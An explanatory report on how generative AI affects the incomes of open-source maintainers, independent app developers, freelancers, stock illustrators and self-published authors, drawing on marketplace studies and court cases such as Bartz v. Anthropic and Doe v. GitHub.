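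Newer AI models more often write their own code instead of using existing packages or services. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* found that custom code made up 21.4% of the choices of Claude Fable, a later Anthropic model, up from 11% two generations earlier. These figures include alternatives to paid services as well as to open-source packages, so they don't show how often an agent replaces a volunteer's work. The increase still shows that the model's assumption is becoming less accurate.

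Users lose less than the model predicts if an agent can write a substitute for a package that no longer exists. Maintainers may lose more, because an agent that writes its own version doesn't even add to the package's downloads, and a growing number of downloads may impress a sponsor or an employer.

Agents still rely on established software for harder tasks. In Amplifying's tests, Claude Fable sometimes wrote its own cache, a temporary store that lets a program fetch data faster. All 16 times it did, it left a note naming Redis, a widely used data store, as the eventual replacement. A small project may never need to switch, but a growing one probably will. Redis will therefore probably lose fewer users to custom code than a small package that one person wrote in a weekend and an agent can now reproduce in minutes.

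## Independent software makers: from more code to more income

Many independent developers write an app and charge for it, without giving any code away. AI raises their income only if the extra code becomes a finished product, people find and use it, and some of them pay. The gain shrinks at nearly every step.

### From code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of AI tools. The first was autocomplete, as in the original GitHub Copilot. The second was supervised agents, which edit and test code while the developer watches. The third was autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and then submit a pull request. The researchers used Microsoft's records of Copilot use and traces that agents leave in public projects to identify when each developer started using the tools.

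People often try a new tool at the start of a busy spell, which would make any tool look effective. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier, when fewer people in the comparison group could have been using AI without the researchers knowing. They then compared each person's output after 21 to 30 weeks with that person's earlier average. As a check, they repeated the analysis for Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Docker's adopters made 23% more commits, against 109% for supervised agents, so the method may exaggerate the effect of AI but probably doesn't account for all of it.

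| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | +30% |

The best-known results, 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases, are the sums in the last column. They combine people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers experienced the whole increase. The averages also give every developer equal weight. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits, but that was only about one extra commit a week. The most active quarter made 62% more, or about 13 extra a week.

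Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as checking and design. The elasticity of substitution here measures how easily more code can make up for a lack of that effort. If output at one stage grows by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

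[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

The values that best fit the autocomplete results are 0.75 for *θ*, the weight of the earlier stage's output, and 0.25 for the elasticity *σ*, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Under the formula, that leads to 54% more files, 30% more commits and, three stages later, 9% more releases, close to the 10% observed. Even with unlimited code, releases would rise by only about 9.5%. Releases rose by more than that with supervised agents, presumably because the agents also help with the later stages, and better agents could raise the limit further.

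A release on GitHub is a new version of a program, which may be a small update to an old one. The release estimates range from 29% for Claude Code to about zero for OpenAI's Codex, and the study doesn't show whether this is because the tools differ or because the people who chose them do. The estimates also leave out anyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adopting the tool, so they miss people who published their first program with AI's help. App-store records are a better place to look for these newcomers.

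### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

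AI may not account for all of the increase. A comparison of developers who used AI with colleagues who didn't in the same month found a gain of about 46%. The rest of the increase reached everybody at once in early 2026, and could have come from AI reviewers and better models, or from something else. The heaviest quarter of AI users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing.

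The company set no limit on AI spending, and by April 2026 Claude Code alone cost it $856 per developer per month. Its developers also had colleagues to review their code, but pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by only 50%, so the company gave much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that measure would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair.

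A person working alone has no colleagues' code to review and can start new projects. Starting new projects helps, because the company's developers gained 44% in projects begun since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. But the company already had customers for whatever its engineers built. In Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer advises firms to make teams smaller and move people to later stages such as releasing and maintaining products, but someone working alone can only move their own hours to those stages.

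He and colleagues measured neither pay nor revenue, so the study can't show who received the gain. The engineers appeared to work slightly more. Their active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) describes similar pressure at an American technology company with about 200 workers, where AI raised productivity over eight months without reducing the amount of work.

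### More apps for the same audience

The number of new apps released each year in Apple's App Store fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, from roughly 890,000, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower in Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?*. It then grew by 30% in 2025, to nearly 600,000. Sellers (2026) reports in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* that about 560,000 more were released in the first half of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier. Yet downloads rose by just 2%, according to Mendes (2026) in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*.

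To measure how many people used the new apps, Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's launches attracted in their first three months. The totals for 2025 were about the same as for 2024 on Apple's and Google's stores, but they fell for Chrome browser extensions. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Among Chrome extensions, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

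The researchers conclude that users weren't finding apps that suited them better either, since such apps would have attracted at least a small audience. But the number of successful apps can rise even as the success rate falls. If launches rise from 40,000 to 70,000 a month while the share reaching ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number of apps reaching ten ratings rises from 8,400 to 9,800. Some users may well have found apps that suited them better, even though the typical new app attracted no audience.

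Poor quality would explain the flat totals, but so would a shortage of attention, since search results and recommendations have no more room than before. The study can't separate the two explanations. The difference matters to developers because more polishing would fix poor quality, but only an audience would fix a lack of attention. Three months is also a short time to find users.

App store download counts don't include software that people make for themselves. When one of the plumbers or accountants Davis imagines builds a tool for their business, they benefit from using it, but a developer who might have sold them the same tool earns nothing.

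### What a new app earns

Revenue from apps other than games rose 14.6% from a year earlier to $24.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Sensor Tower figures in Schwarzenbach (2026), *App Store-Umsätze*. Mobile game revenue fell 4.5% to $19.2 billion, so the whole market grew by about 5% while the number of new iPhone apps doubled. Generative AI apps, which include the AI companies' own chatbots, were the most important source of growth.

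RevenueCat, which handles subscription payments for apps, has closer data on small sellers. Its *State of Subscription Apps 2026* (2026) covers more than 115,000 apps, and PPC Land's *The app middle class is dying* puts the company's share of worldwide subscription-app revenue at about 20%. Launches of subscription apps rose from about 2,000 a month in January 2022 to more than 14,700 in January 2026, according to Subscription Insider's *RevenueCat Data Shows Subscription App Growth Concentrating at the Top*. Income from apps is concentrated, much as it is in music. Apps launched before 2020 still received 69% of the revenue. The top tenth of apps grew by 306% in a year and the median app by 5.3%, while the bottom quarter shrank by a third or more.

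| Share of new apps that reach | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a month | 19% | 17% |
| $10,000 a month | 5.3% | 4.6% |

These shares, which 9to5Mac reports from the same data, fell much less than the number of launches rose, so more developers are probably reaching each level even though any one app has a lower chance. The chance of reaching $10,000 a month fell by 13%. At those odds, someone who used AI to launch 30% more apps could expect about 13% more successes, while someone who launched no more than before could expect 13% fewer. As in the logo example, the tool helps its user relative to people without it, but part of the gain disappears because others have it too.

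Subscription Insider describes the 4.6% as the share of apps that reach $10,000 a month within two years, so many of them must have come out before coding agents were common, and the odds may have worsened since. These amounts are also revenue, not profit. A developer whose app brings in $1,000 a month and who spends as much on AI as the company that He and colleagues studied would have $144 left before the app store's commission. Most people working alone can get by on a much cheaper subscription, but more than four in five new apps don't reach $1,000 a month.

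### When the customer can build it

AI also limits what a developer can charge. Malo and colleagues compare the cost of buying a program with the full cost of building one, which includes checking it, moving data into it, running it, maintaining it and dealing with failures. A customer has reason to build when building costs less than buying.

Suppose a shop pays $15 a month, or $180 a year, for an invoicing tool. Building and maintaining its own version would take the owner eight hours in the first year, or $240 at $30 an hour, so the shop keeps its subscription. If a better agent cuts the work to five hours, or $150, the seller has to charge less than $12.50 a month to keep the customer. The shop then gains $30 a year without building anything, because the seller knows that it could.

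Rival developers can copy a product just as cheaply. Malo and colleagues found 575 possible open-source alternatives to a selection of commercial programs, but had not confirmed that all of them do the same job. One project, Craft, published 12 applications in 12 days, all early versions of unknown reliability. Installations of the commercial programs that the researchers tracked were still growing, so customers had not abandoned commercial software in large numbers. The small, simple apps that one person can most easily build are also the most exposed to both kinds of competition.

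### One-person companies

Carta, which keeps ownership records for American start-ups, found that the share of new start-ups with a single founder rose from about 24% in 2019 to about 36% in the first half of 2025. Much of that rise came before coding agents existed, so AI can't be the only cause. A company with one founder may also have many employees.

The programmer Maor Shlomo had one of the most publicised successes. He founded Base44 alone and sold it to the website-building company Wix for $80 million in June 2025, when it was about six months old and had eight employees. TechCrunch reported at the time that Base44 had 250,000 users and had made a profit of $189,000 in May, after paying for the AI models it used.

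Shlomo had already co-founded a well-funded data company, so he was not a typical beginner. Base44's product was also unusual. It lets people create apps by describing them, so its customers were people who hoped to make software with AI. Base44 could earn money from them whether or not anybody used their apps.

Successes like this are more likely to become news than the apps with nine ratings. Suppose 10,000 people launch an app and 5% of them, or 500, make a living from it. If AI raises that number to 40,000 people and only 3% succeed, there will be 1,200 success stories, more than twice as many, even though each person's chance has fallen by two fifths. Someone judging by the stories would think the odds had improved. Measuring the typical return would require following everyone who started, including those who gave up, and counting their hours.

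Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who is using AI to code?* that uneven use of AI could widen gaps in skill and income between developers. They examined the work of 160,097 developers and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. According to He and colleagues, the gains in that study went mostly to experienced developers. This may be compatible with the larger percentage gains that Demirer and colleagues found among the least active developers, because a skilled programmer may post little on GitHub, and a large percentage increase from a very low base is still small in absolute terms.

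### AI advice for small businesses

A person who sells software also has to set prices, find customers and decide what to make next. A randomised trial in Kenya tested whether AI helps small business owners with this kind of work. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave some of the 640 owners an AI adviser, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that they could consult through WhatsApp. The others received an ordinary business guide.

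On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue or profit. Businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15%, while struggling ones did about 8% worse. Both groups of owners asked for advice, so access alone doesn't explain the difference. Owners have to choose which problem to raise and recognise which suggestions would work, and successful owners may be better at both.

Few of these businesses had anything to do with software, and GPT-4 is far behind today's models, which can carry out tasks as well as advise on them. But unlike the app-store figures, the trial measured the income of everyone who received the tool, including those it didn't help. A similar trial with independent developers would have to give a coding agent to some, withhold it from others and compare their hourly earnings a year or two later. METR struggled to find developers willing to work without AI,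 which suggests that few would now agree to go without the agent.

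## Freelance writers and illustrators

Freelance marketplaces such as Upwork record who gets each job and often what it pays, so their data are a better guide to income than app downloads or GitHub activity. Writers and illustrators sell either their time, by taking commissions, or finished works such as stock images and novels. Their customers can now use the same AI tools they do.

### The first months after ChatGPT

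Most studies of these marketplaces use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers compare how work changed after a model came out in trades that AI could largely do, such as copywriting, and in trades it could not yet do, such as video editing. If writers went from ten jobs a year to eight while video editors went from ten to nine, researchers would attribute one of the writers' two lost jobs to AI and the other to whatever affected both groups.

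This comparison works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount and neither group affects the other. If writers who lost work start bidding for video editing jobs, for example, each editor gets fewer jobs, and the measured effect on writers is too small.

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied about 80,000 Upwork freelancers between January 2022 and April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, the number of jobs that writers, editors and proofreaders got each month fell by 2%, and their monthly earnings fell by 5.2%, relative to freelancers in less affected trades. The image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, released earlier in 2022, had almost the same effect on designers and illustrators. The average freelancer earned about $200 a month on the platform, so the loss was roughly $10. Earnings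 fell by more than the number of jobs, which suggests that the typical job also paid less. Upwork's data on hours were too patchy to show whether these jobs also took less time.

*Who is AI replacing?*, by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to posts for work that depends on manual skills. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the study covered 1.4 million posts and that posts for writing alone fell by 30%. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that posts for image creation fell by 17%.

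A 21% fall in posts and a 2% fall in jobs can both be right. Many posts never lead to a hire, and clients who were less serious about hiring may have been the first to try ChatGPT instead. If some writers also left the platform, the remaining jobs were shared among fewer people. Hui and colleagues could see only profiles that were still open in April 2023, so they missed anyone who had given up and closed their account. They also missed work outside Upwork, so a writer who persuaded a regular client to pay directly would look like one who had lost the client.

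### Demand up to 2026

The early studies cover a few months and much weaker models than today's. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. They measured each trade's exposure as the share of its tasks for which a language model could cut the time by at least half, which was 2% for photography, 20% for accounting and 80% for legal translation. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed trades fell by about 7% relative to trades with no exposure, and in the year to March 2026 the difference was 9.6%. The true fall is probably larger, because they added one to each person's number of contracts before taking logarithms, which understates percentage changes for people with few contracts.

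Other kinds of freelance work grew. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted the job posts on a leading platform into 116 groups by skill. After ChatGPT's release, demand rose only for skills that complement AI or that AI doesn't affect. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* notes that in complementary work, such as machine learning programming, skilled freelancers gained while demand for beginners fell.

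People who lost work have a hard time getting the new jobs, because a copywriter who moves into machine learning starts as a beginner. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which translators completed fewer tasks and earned less, but some freelancers did well by offering services that complement AI. Siddiq and Zhang think few people change trades entirely. Their data includes only people who already had a contract in 2022, so it can't show how much of the new work went to newcomers.

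Learning a new trade also takes time that a freelancer with falling income may not have. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that falling pay and reduced learning can reinforce each other. As the market pays less for their existing skills, freelancers may rely on AI to finish jobs quickly and learn less from the work, which leaves them with less to offer later. The paper presents this as a risk and does not measure it. Freelancers do use AI to explore new skills, but they hesitate to make it their main way to learn because its answers are inconsistent and take time to check.

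### Why a smaller skill gap can lower everyone's price

In the writing and customer support experiments mentioned earlier, AI raised the output of weaker workers most. This does not necessarily raise beginners' incomes, because a freelancer's pay also depends on what the client could get elsewhere.

Suppose a client wants an article. Before AI, an expert's version is worth $300 to the client and a novice's is worth $150. If the client writes it, the article is worth $50 after allowing for the client's time. The client will therefore pay an expert at most $250 and a novice at most $100, because above those prices the client would do better to write it. AI then improves everyone's work, but it improves the expert's the least.

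| Who writes the article | Value before AI | Value with AI | Price before AI | Price if only freelancers use AI | Price if clients use it too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | $50 | $220 | – | – | – |
| Novice | $150 | $270 | $100 | $100 | $50 |
| Expert | $300 | $320 | $250 | $150 | $100 |

If only freelancers have the tool, it brings novices' articles closer in quality to the expert's, but competition among novices keeps their price at $100 per article. The expert's article is now worth only $50 more than a novice's, so the expert can charge no more than $150.

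Once clients use the tool as well, they can produce something worth $220 alone. A novice adds only $50 to that and an expert only $100, so both prices fall, even though both freelancers write better articles than before. If AI also cuts the work from five hours to three, the novice's hourly pay falls from $20 to about $17, and the expert's from $50 to about $33. Their incomes become more equal because the novice loses less, but the client receives the gain, as in the logo example.

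The marketplace evidence fits part of this. Hui and colleagues found that experience and good reviews did not protect freelancers, and that the best freelancers may have lost the most. In a later article for Brookings, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, they suggest that clients see less reason to pay extra for a strong reputation when cheaper freelancers can produce similar work.

Siddiq and Zhang divided freelancers into two halves by how much work their profiles had attracted before ChatGPT. In the most exposed trades, orders for the half that had attracted more work had fallen by about 10% relative to the other half by the final year, over and above any such change in unexposed trades. People who do unusually well often fall back towards the average, but that should happen in unexposed trades too, so it should not explain the difference. Orders also shifted towards freelancers with lower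 hourly rates, by about 8% in the final year, but over the whole period since ChatGPT's release this shift was too small to distinguish from chance.

The study doesn't show whether prices fell. Siddiq and Zhang saw each person's advertised hourly rate only once, in March 2026, and 61% of contracts were for a fixed price. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, gives some idea of how clients might push prices down. Most of the freelancers used AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market but thought it would replace other people. Their accounts suggest that clients who know how quickly AI can produce a draft base the price on that shorter working time, though thirty interviews can't show how common this is.

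### Stock images and fan art

An illustrator can also upload finished pictures to a stock library, where businesses and journalists pay to use them. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest, which began accepting AI images in December 2022 if artists labelled them. For legal reasons, the library kept AI images out of some markets, including images containing brand names, and the researchers used those markets for comparison.

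*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), the Ryan Institute's summary of a talk by Goldberg, gives newer estimates. In the table, 100 is the level expected if the library had not admitted AI images. The last column is the difference between the previous two columns, calculated on the assumption that no artist belongs to both groups.

| | Without the change | Total after it | Artists or images without AI | Artists or images with AI |
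|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active artists | 100 | 147 | 71 | 76 |
| Images produced | 100 | 236 | 85 | 151 |
| Images sold | 100 | 182 | 72 | 110 |

Buyers seem to have gained. They bought 82% more images, and the researchers' measure of quality, which predicts how well an image will sell, rose by 10%. But buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, so some may just have used more of their allowance.

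On these rough figures, the average artist using AI sold about 45% more images than an artist would have sold without the change, but had to produce twice as many. Artists who didn't use AI lost 28% of their sales as a group, and 29% of them became inactive, so those who stayed sold about as much on average as the whole group had before. The weakest sellers probably left first, which alone should have raised the average, so many of those who stayed may have lost sales too.

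The library charges the same for every image and pays artists 33% of the net price, so prices could not fall as they did in the logo example. Instead, artists who did not use AI lost orders. The library keeps the rest of the net price, so it benefits from higher sales no matter who makes the images.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Goldberg and Lam's 2025 version put the rise in sales at 39%, less than half the later estimate, though both versions found effects in the same directions. Artists who did not use AI responded by moving into niches, but these may not protect them for long. In the 2025 results, production in some niche markets shifted almost completely to AI.

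Illustrators on Pixiv, a Japanese website for anime- and manga-style art, also posted less. They post pictures for free to attract paying subscribers and commissions. In October 2022 the company behind NovelAI released an image generator that was unusually good at this style. By November AI accounted for 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of comics, where a character has to look the same in every panel. Using comic artists as the comparison group, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* that illustrators who didn't use AI posted 10.1% less after the release, and those with links to commercial sites posted 14.3% less. Each picture also attracted fewer bookmarks, a sign that illustrators were losing the attention they need to find paying customers.

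Kim and colleagues found that fewer than 0.5% of existing creators started using AI. Newcomers therefore probably received most of whatever AI users gained, although the researchers didn't measure income.

### New books on Amazon

The number of new e-books on Amazon rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to about 300,000 a month in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. In a press report quoted by FlowingData, Amazon said its own figures did not show such a large increase, but declined to share them.

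Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, ran detection software on more than 50,000 titles and found AI text in over half of the books from 2025. To estimate what readers gained, they compared the value of all new books with that of only the new books without AI. The AI books raised user surplus by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. Under other assumptions about how readily readers switch between books, the 2025 figure ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%. The gain is small given that the number of books nearly tripled. The additional titles did not improve the 200 most popular new books in each category and month, but they did improve the choice among less popular ones.

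Books with AI text received about 61% fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month. Most of this gap exists because new and less successful authors are more likely to use AI. But when the same author wrote both kinds of book, the ones with AI text still received fewer ratings, and the difference was a little over a third of the original gap. AI has therefore helped many people publish a book but has not made them as popular as established authors. The gap shrank each year.

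Authors who had published before 2023 released more books after AI arrived, and Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI did not displace them. These authors may still have earned less per book.

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined sales of 14,419 genre novels, nearly all self-published, that were released between January 2023 and March 2026. The number of these books selling in a given quarter grew 19-fold, while their revenue grew ninefold. This comparison overstates the fall in revenue per book because the sample contains no books from before 2023. Its early quarters therefore consist almost entirely of new releases, while later quarters include more older titles, which usually sell less.

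Their comparison of new releases is more convincing. For books without any AI text, revenue from advance orders and the first 90 days on sale fell in seven of eight genres between 2023 and 2025. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI arrived latest and revenue per book rose by 35%. Revenue from books without AI fell most in genres with many AI books, especially where many titles were available through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. On Kindle Unlimited, as on Spotify, an extra title mostly takes attention from the others.

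Other changes in the popularity of these genres could have produced the same pattern. Reimers and Waldfogel also found that the number of ratings per human-written book stayed roughly constant. But their sample covers every category of e-book, and a self-published romance is probably easier to replace with an AI-generated one than most other books are.

### Creators who earned more

Some novelists have earned a great deal with AI. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' data, the most successful author name grossed $1.7 million, before Amazon's share, from eight books with substantial AI text. One such book sold more than 80,000 copies. Publishing many books is a less reliable route. An author known as Coral Hart reportedly released over 200 romance novels in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of roughly 250 per book.

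Books with substantial AI text made up 20% of the sample and earned 11% of the revenue, so the average one earned about half as much as a book without AI. If an AI-assisted book took a tenth of the time to write, its author still earned more per hour. None of these studies recorded authors' hours, so the typical novelist who uses AI may be doing better or worse than before.

Official American data are also more encouraging than data from the marketplaces. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* compares artistic occupations with more and less exposure to AI between 2017 and 2024. It finds little evidence that exposure reduced earnings up to 2023, and some of its estimates are slightly positive. However, it measures exposure to language models, which may be a poor measure of a painter's exposure to image generators. One of its two data sources is a survey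 of employers that leaves out the self-employed. Salaried artists may therefore have kept their pay while those who sell one picture at a time were losing orders.

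## Copyright and open licences: who is paid when AI learns from or rebuilds their work

The writers and programmers who now compete with AI tools also helped make them, because AI companies trained their models on their books and code. If the companies had to pay for that material, its authors would receive part of the gain even when their own sales fell. The outcome in American courts has so far depended mostly on how a company obtained its copies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the owners of books it had taken from pirate websites, while programmers who sued over code that was free to download have won nothing.

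### Bartz v. Anthropic

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in 2024 for using their books without permission. According to the law blog IP Update, Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate websites. It had also bought printed books, removed the bindings and scanned every page.

In American law, fair use allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the work's market. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup treated Anthropic's AI training and its permanent library of books as separate uses. He held that training was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative", and that scanning purchased books was too, according to a summary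 by Barry Sookman (2025). He did not extend fair use to the pirated library copies. In a passage quoted on the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), he stressed that Anthropic kept pirated copies even after deciding never to train on them again.

Under this ruling, a company that buys one copy of a book can train on it without paying for a licence. Buying one copy of every book in the later settlement at $20 each would have cost less than $10 million. The author would receive the usual royalty on one sale, or nothing if the company bought the book second-hand.

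Alsup then allowed the owners of the pirated books to sue as a group, but only over the piracy. Damages can reach $150,000 a work, which put the theoretical maximum at about $72 billion. The two sides settled for $1.5 billion in August 2025, before trial. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the deal in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), noting that about $3,000 a work was four times the statutory minimum of $750.

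The settlement pays authors for piracy, not for training. Anthropic says it used no part of the two pirated collections to train any model it has released commercially, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Authors gave up claims only over past copying, so they can still sue over the output of Anthropic's models or anything the company does later.

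The law on training is also unsettled. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* says that Alsup's ruling on training applies only to the three authors who brought the case. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that 13 authors asked to appeal a similar ruling in Meta's favour, arguing that judges had already disagreed on the question. The Third Circuit appeals court ruled against a legal research start-up in a dispute over content from the legal database Westlaw. The court said the case was not about generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect to see its reasoning tested in AI cases almost immediately.

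### Which authors are paid, and how much

The settlement covered only books that Anthropic had downloaded from one of two pirate libraries and that had an ISBN or an Amazon identification number. The owner also had to have registered the book with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Only 482,460 works met these conditions, about 7% of the seven million.

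Authors who had not registered their copyrights in time get nothing from the settlement, even if Anthropic pirated their books. They can still sue separately, as Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes, and some people outside the settlement have. But the law offers fixed damages only to owners who registered in time. Anyone else has to prove an actual loss, which for a single pirated copy may be little more than the price of the book. Some authors had relied on their publisher to register for them. Macmillan has offered to compensate authors who lost an award because it failed to register their books.

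Owners claimed 440,490 works, 91% of those eligible. The court cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they had requested to about $101.6 million. After those fees and roughly $15 million in administrative costs, the fund comes to about $3,140 per claimed work. The first instalment, $2,203.56, is about 70% of the award, which implies a total of about $3,150. The payments in the table are based on that total and the standard split between author and publisher.

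| Author's situation | Share of the award | Payment per book |
|---|---|---|
| Self-published, or the publisher's rights have ended | 100% | $3,150 |
| One author with a trade or university press | 50% | $1,575 |
| Two co-authors with such a publisher | 25% each | $788 each |
| Book not registered in time | None | $0 |

An author and publisher can choose a different split if their contract calls for one, and textbooks have no standard split. Self-published authors who registered their work do best, receiving twice as much per book as an author with a publisher. But the payment is the same whether a book sold a hundred copies or a million, and it comes only once, so it will not grow if AI-generated novels take more of an author's readers.

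According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments would go out in the week of 23 November 2026. The other 30% depends on Anthropic's final contribution, which is due within 30 days of its stock market flotation in mid-November. Disputed claims take longer. The Authors Guild said some publishers had claimed the whole award by mistake. Powers (2026), in *Anthropic Settlement*, complained that the administrator still listed seven books as disputed even though author and publisher agreed on the split.

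### Licensing deals

If training on a purchased copy is fair use, an AI company has less reason to pay for a licence. It may still pay to avoid a lawsuit, or to get material it can't buy in a shop, such as a website's full archive and a steady supply of new posts. Whether the people who created the material share in that money depends largely on whether the seller needs their consent.

In November 2024, HarperCollins asked some of its authors to accept a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 to use a book for three years, with half going to the author. Authors could refuse, and their $2,500 share is more than the $1,575 from the Anthropic settlement.

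Websites that publish their users' writing usually obtain the right to license it through their terms of service. Reddit disclosed in its 2024 share prospectus that it had signed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. The people who wrote the posts received none of the money. In the same year, Stack Overflow agreed to supply OpenAI with answers that programmers had written for free, and some of them tried to delete their answers in protest. Musicians without a label are in a similar position, because AI companies made their music licensing deals with companies that control large catalogues.

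### What an open licence asks for

Most open-source programmers never expected a fee. The widely used MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the code, provided that copies include the author's copyright notice and the licence text. Copyleft licences also require users to share their changes on the same terms. One of them, the AGPL, extends this duty to companies that let customers use a changed version over the internet. GitHub notes in a post on AI legislation that open-source licences are meant to be perpetual and irrevocable, so a maintainer who objects to AI can't withdraw permission for code that is already public.

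Attribution matters even when the code is free, because many maintainers work partly for reputation. In *Who Is Open Source About?*, Lefkowitz (2026) notes that maintainers also hope some users will report faults or become co-developers. Users are less likely to do either if an AI tool supplies the code without the maintainer's name.

Attribution is hard to apply to a trained model because the model consists of numerical parameters, not files with notices attached. If a model writes a short function for checking email addresses that resembles code in 400 projects, naming one author would be arbitrary, and naming all 400 would give none of them much credit. But if the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, a search of the training data could find the source.

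Copyleft takes effect when someone distributes a changed version of the code, but an AI company that keeps its model on its own servers distributes only the model's answers. The AGPL also covers changed versions that people use over a network, but it would apply only if a court regarded the model as a changed version of the programs it learned from. If the model were a changed version of all of them, the company would have to satisfy thousands of licences at once, some of which conflict.

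An open licence lets people use code on certain conditions. If an AI company's use of the code is fair use, it doesn't need permission, so ignoring those conditions wouldn't infringe copyright. Programmers would then have to argue that the licence is also a contract and that the company broke it.

### Doe v. GitHub

Anonymous programmers sued OpenAI, GitHub and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, in 2022 over Copilot and Codex. Their complaint gave examples in which Copilot had reproduced their code almost word for word, without their names or licence terms. The district court dismissed most of the original claims, including fraud and interference with contracts, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. One claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and two for breach of contract remained.

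The Act prohibits removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name, a copyright notice or licence terms. The district court dismissed this claim too, and the programmers appealed. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), decided on 16 September, three Ninth Circuit judges agreed that the programmers faced a real risk of harm but upheld the dismissal. They reasoned that Copilot creates a new work that never had a notice, rather than removing one from an existing copy. On this reading, tearing the copyright page out of a book may break the rule, but writing a very similar book from memory doesn't, although it may still infringe copyright.

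The programmers also had an "input" theory, about training rather than Copilot's answers, but the judges refused to consider it because the programmers had forfeited the argument. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a company breaks the law by stripping out notices while preparing training data.

Technology companies welcomed the decision. *Doe v. Github* (2026), by CCIA, an industry association that supported GitHub in court, says a broader rule would have exposed AI developers to a claim whenever their tools' output resembled existing code. It adds that the ruling is not a blanket defence, because close similarity can still be evidence that someone removed a notice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that also filed a brief, called the result a win for programmers (Mullin, 2026, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*). An independent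 developer who sells an app written with Copilot benefits, because a broader rule could have made the developer liable for notices that Copilot left out. But the programmers whose code trained Copilot lose a way to enforce attribution.

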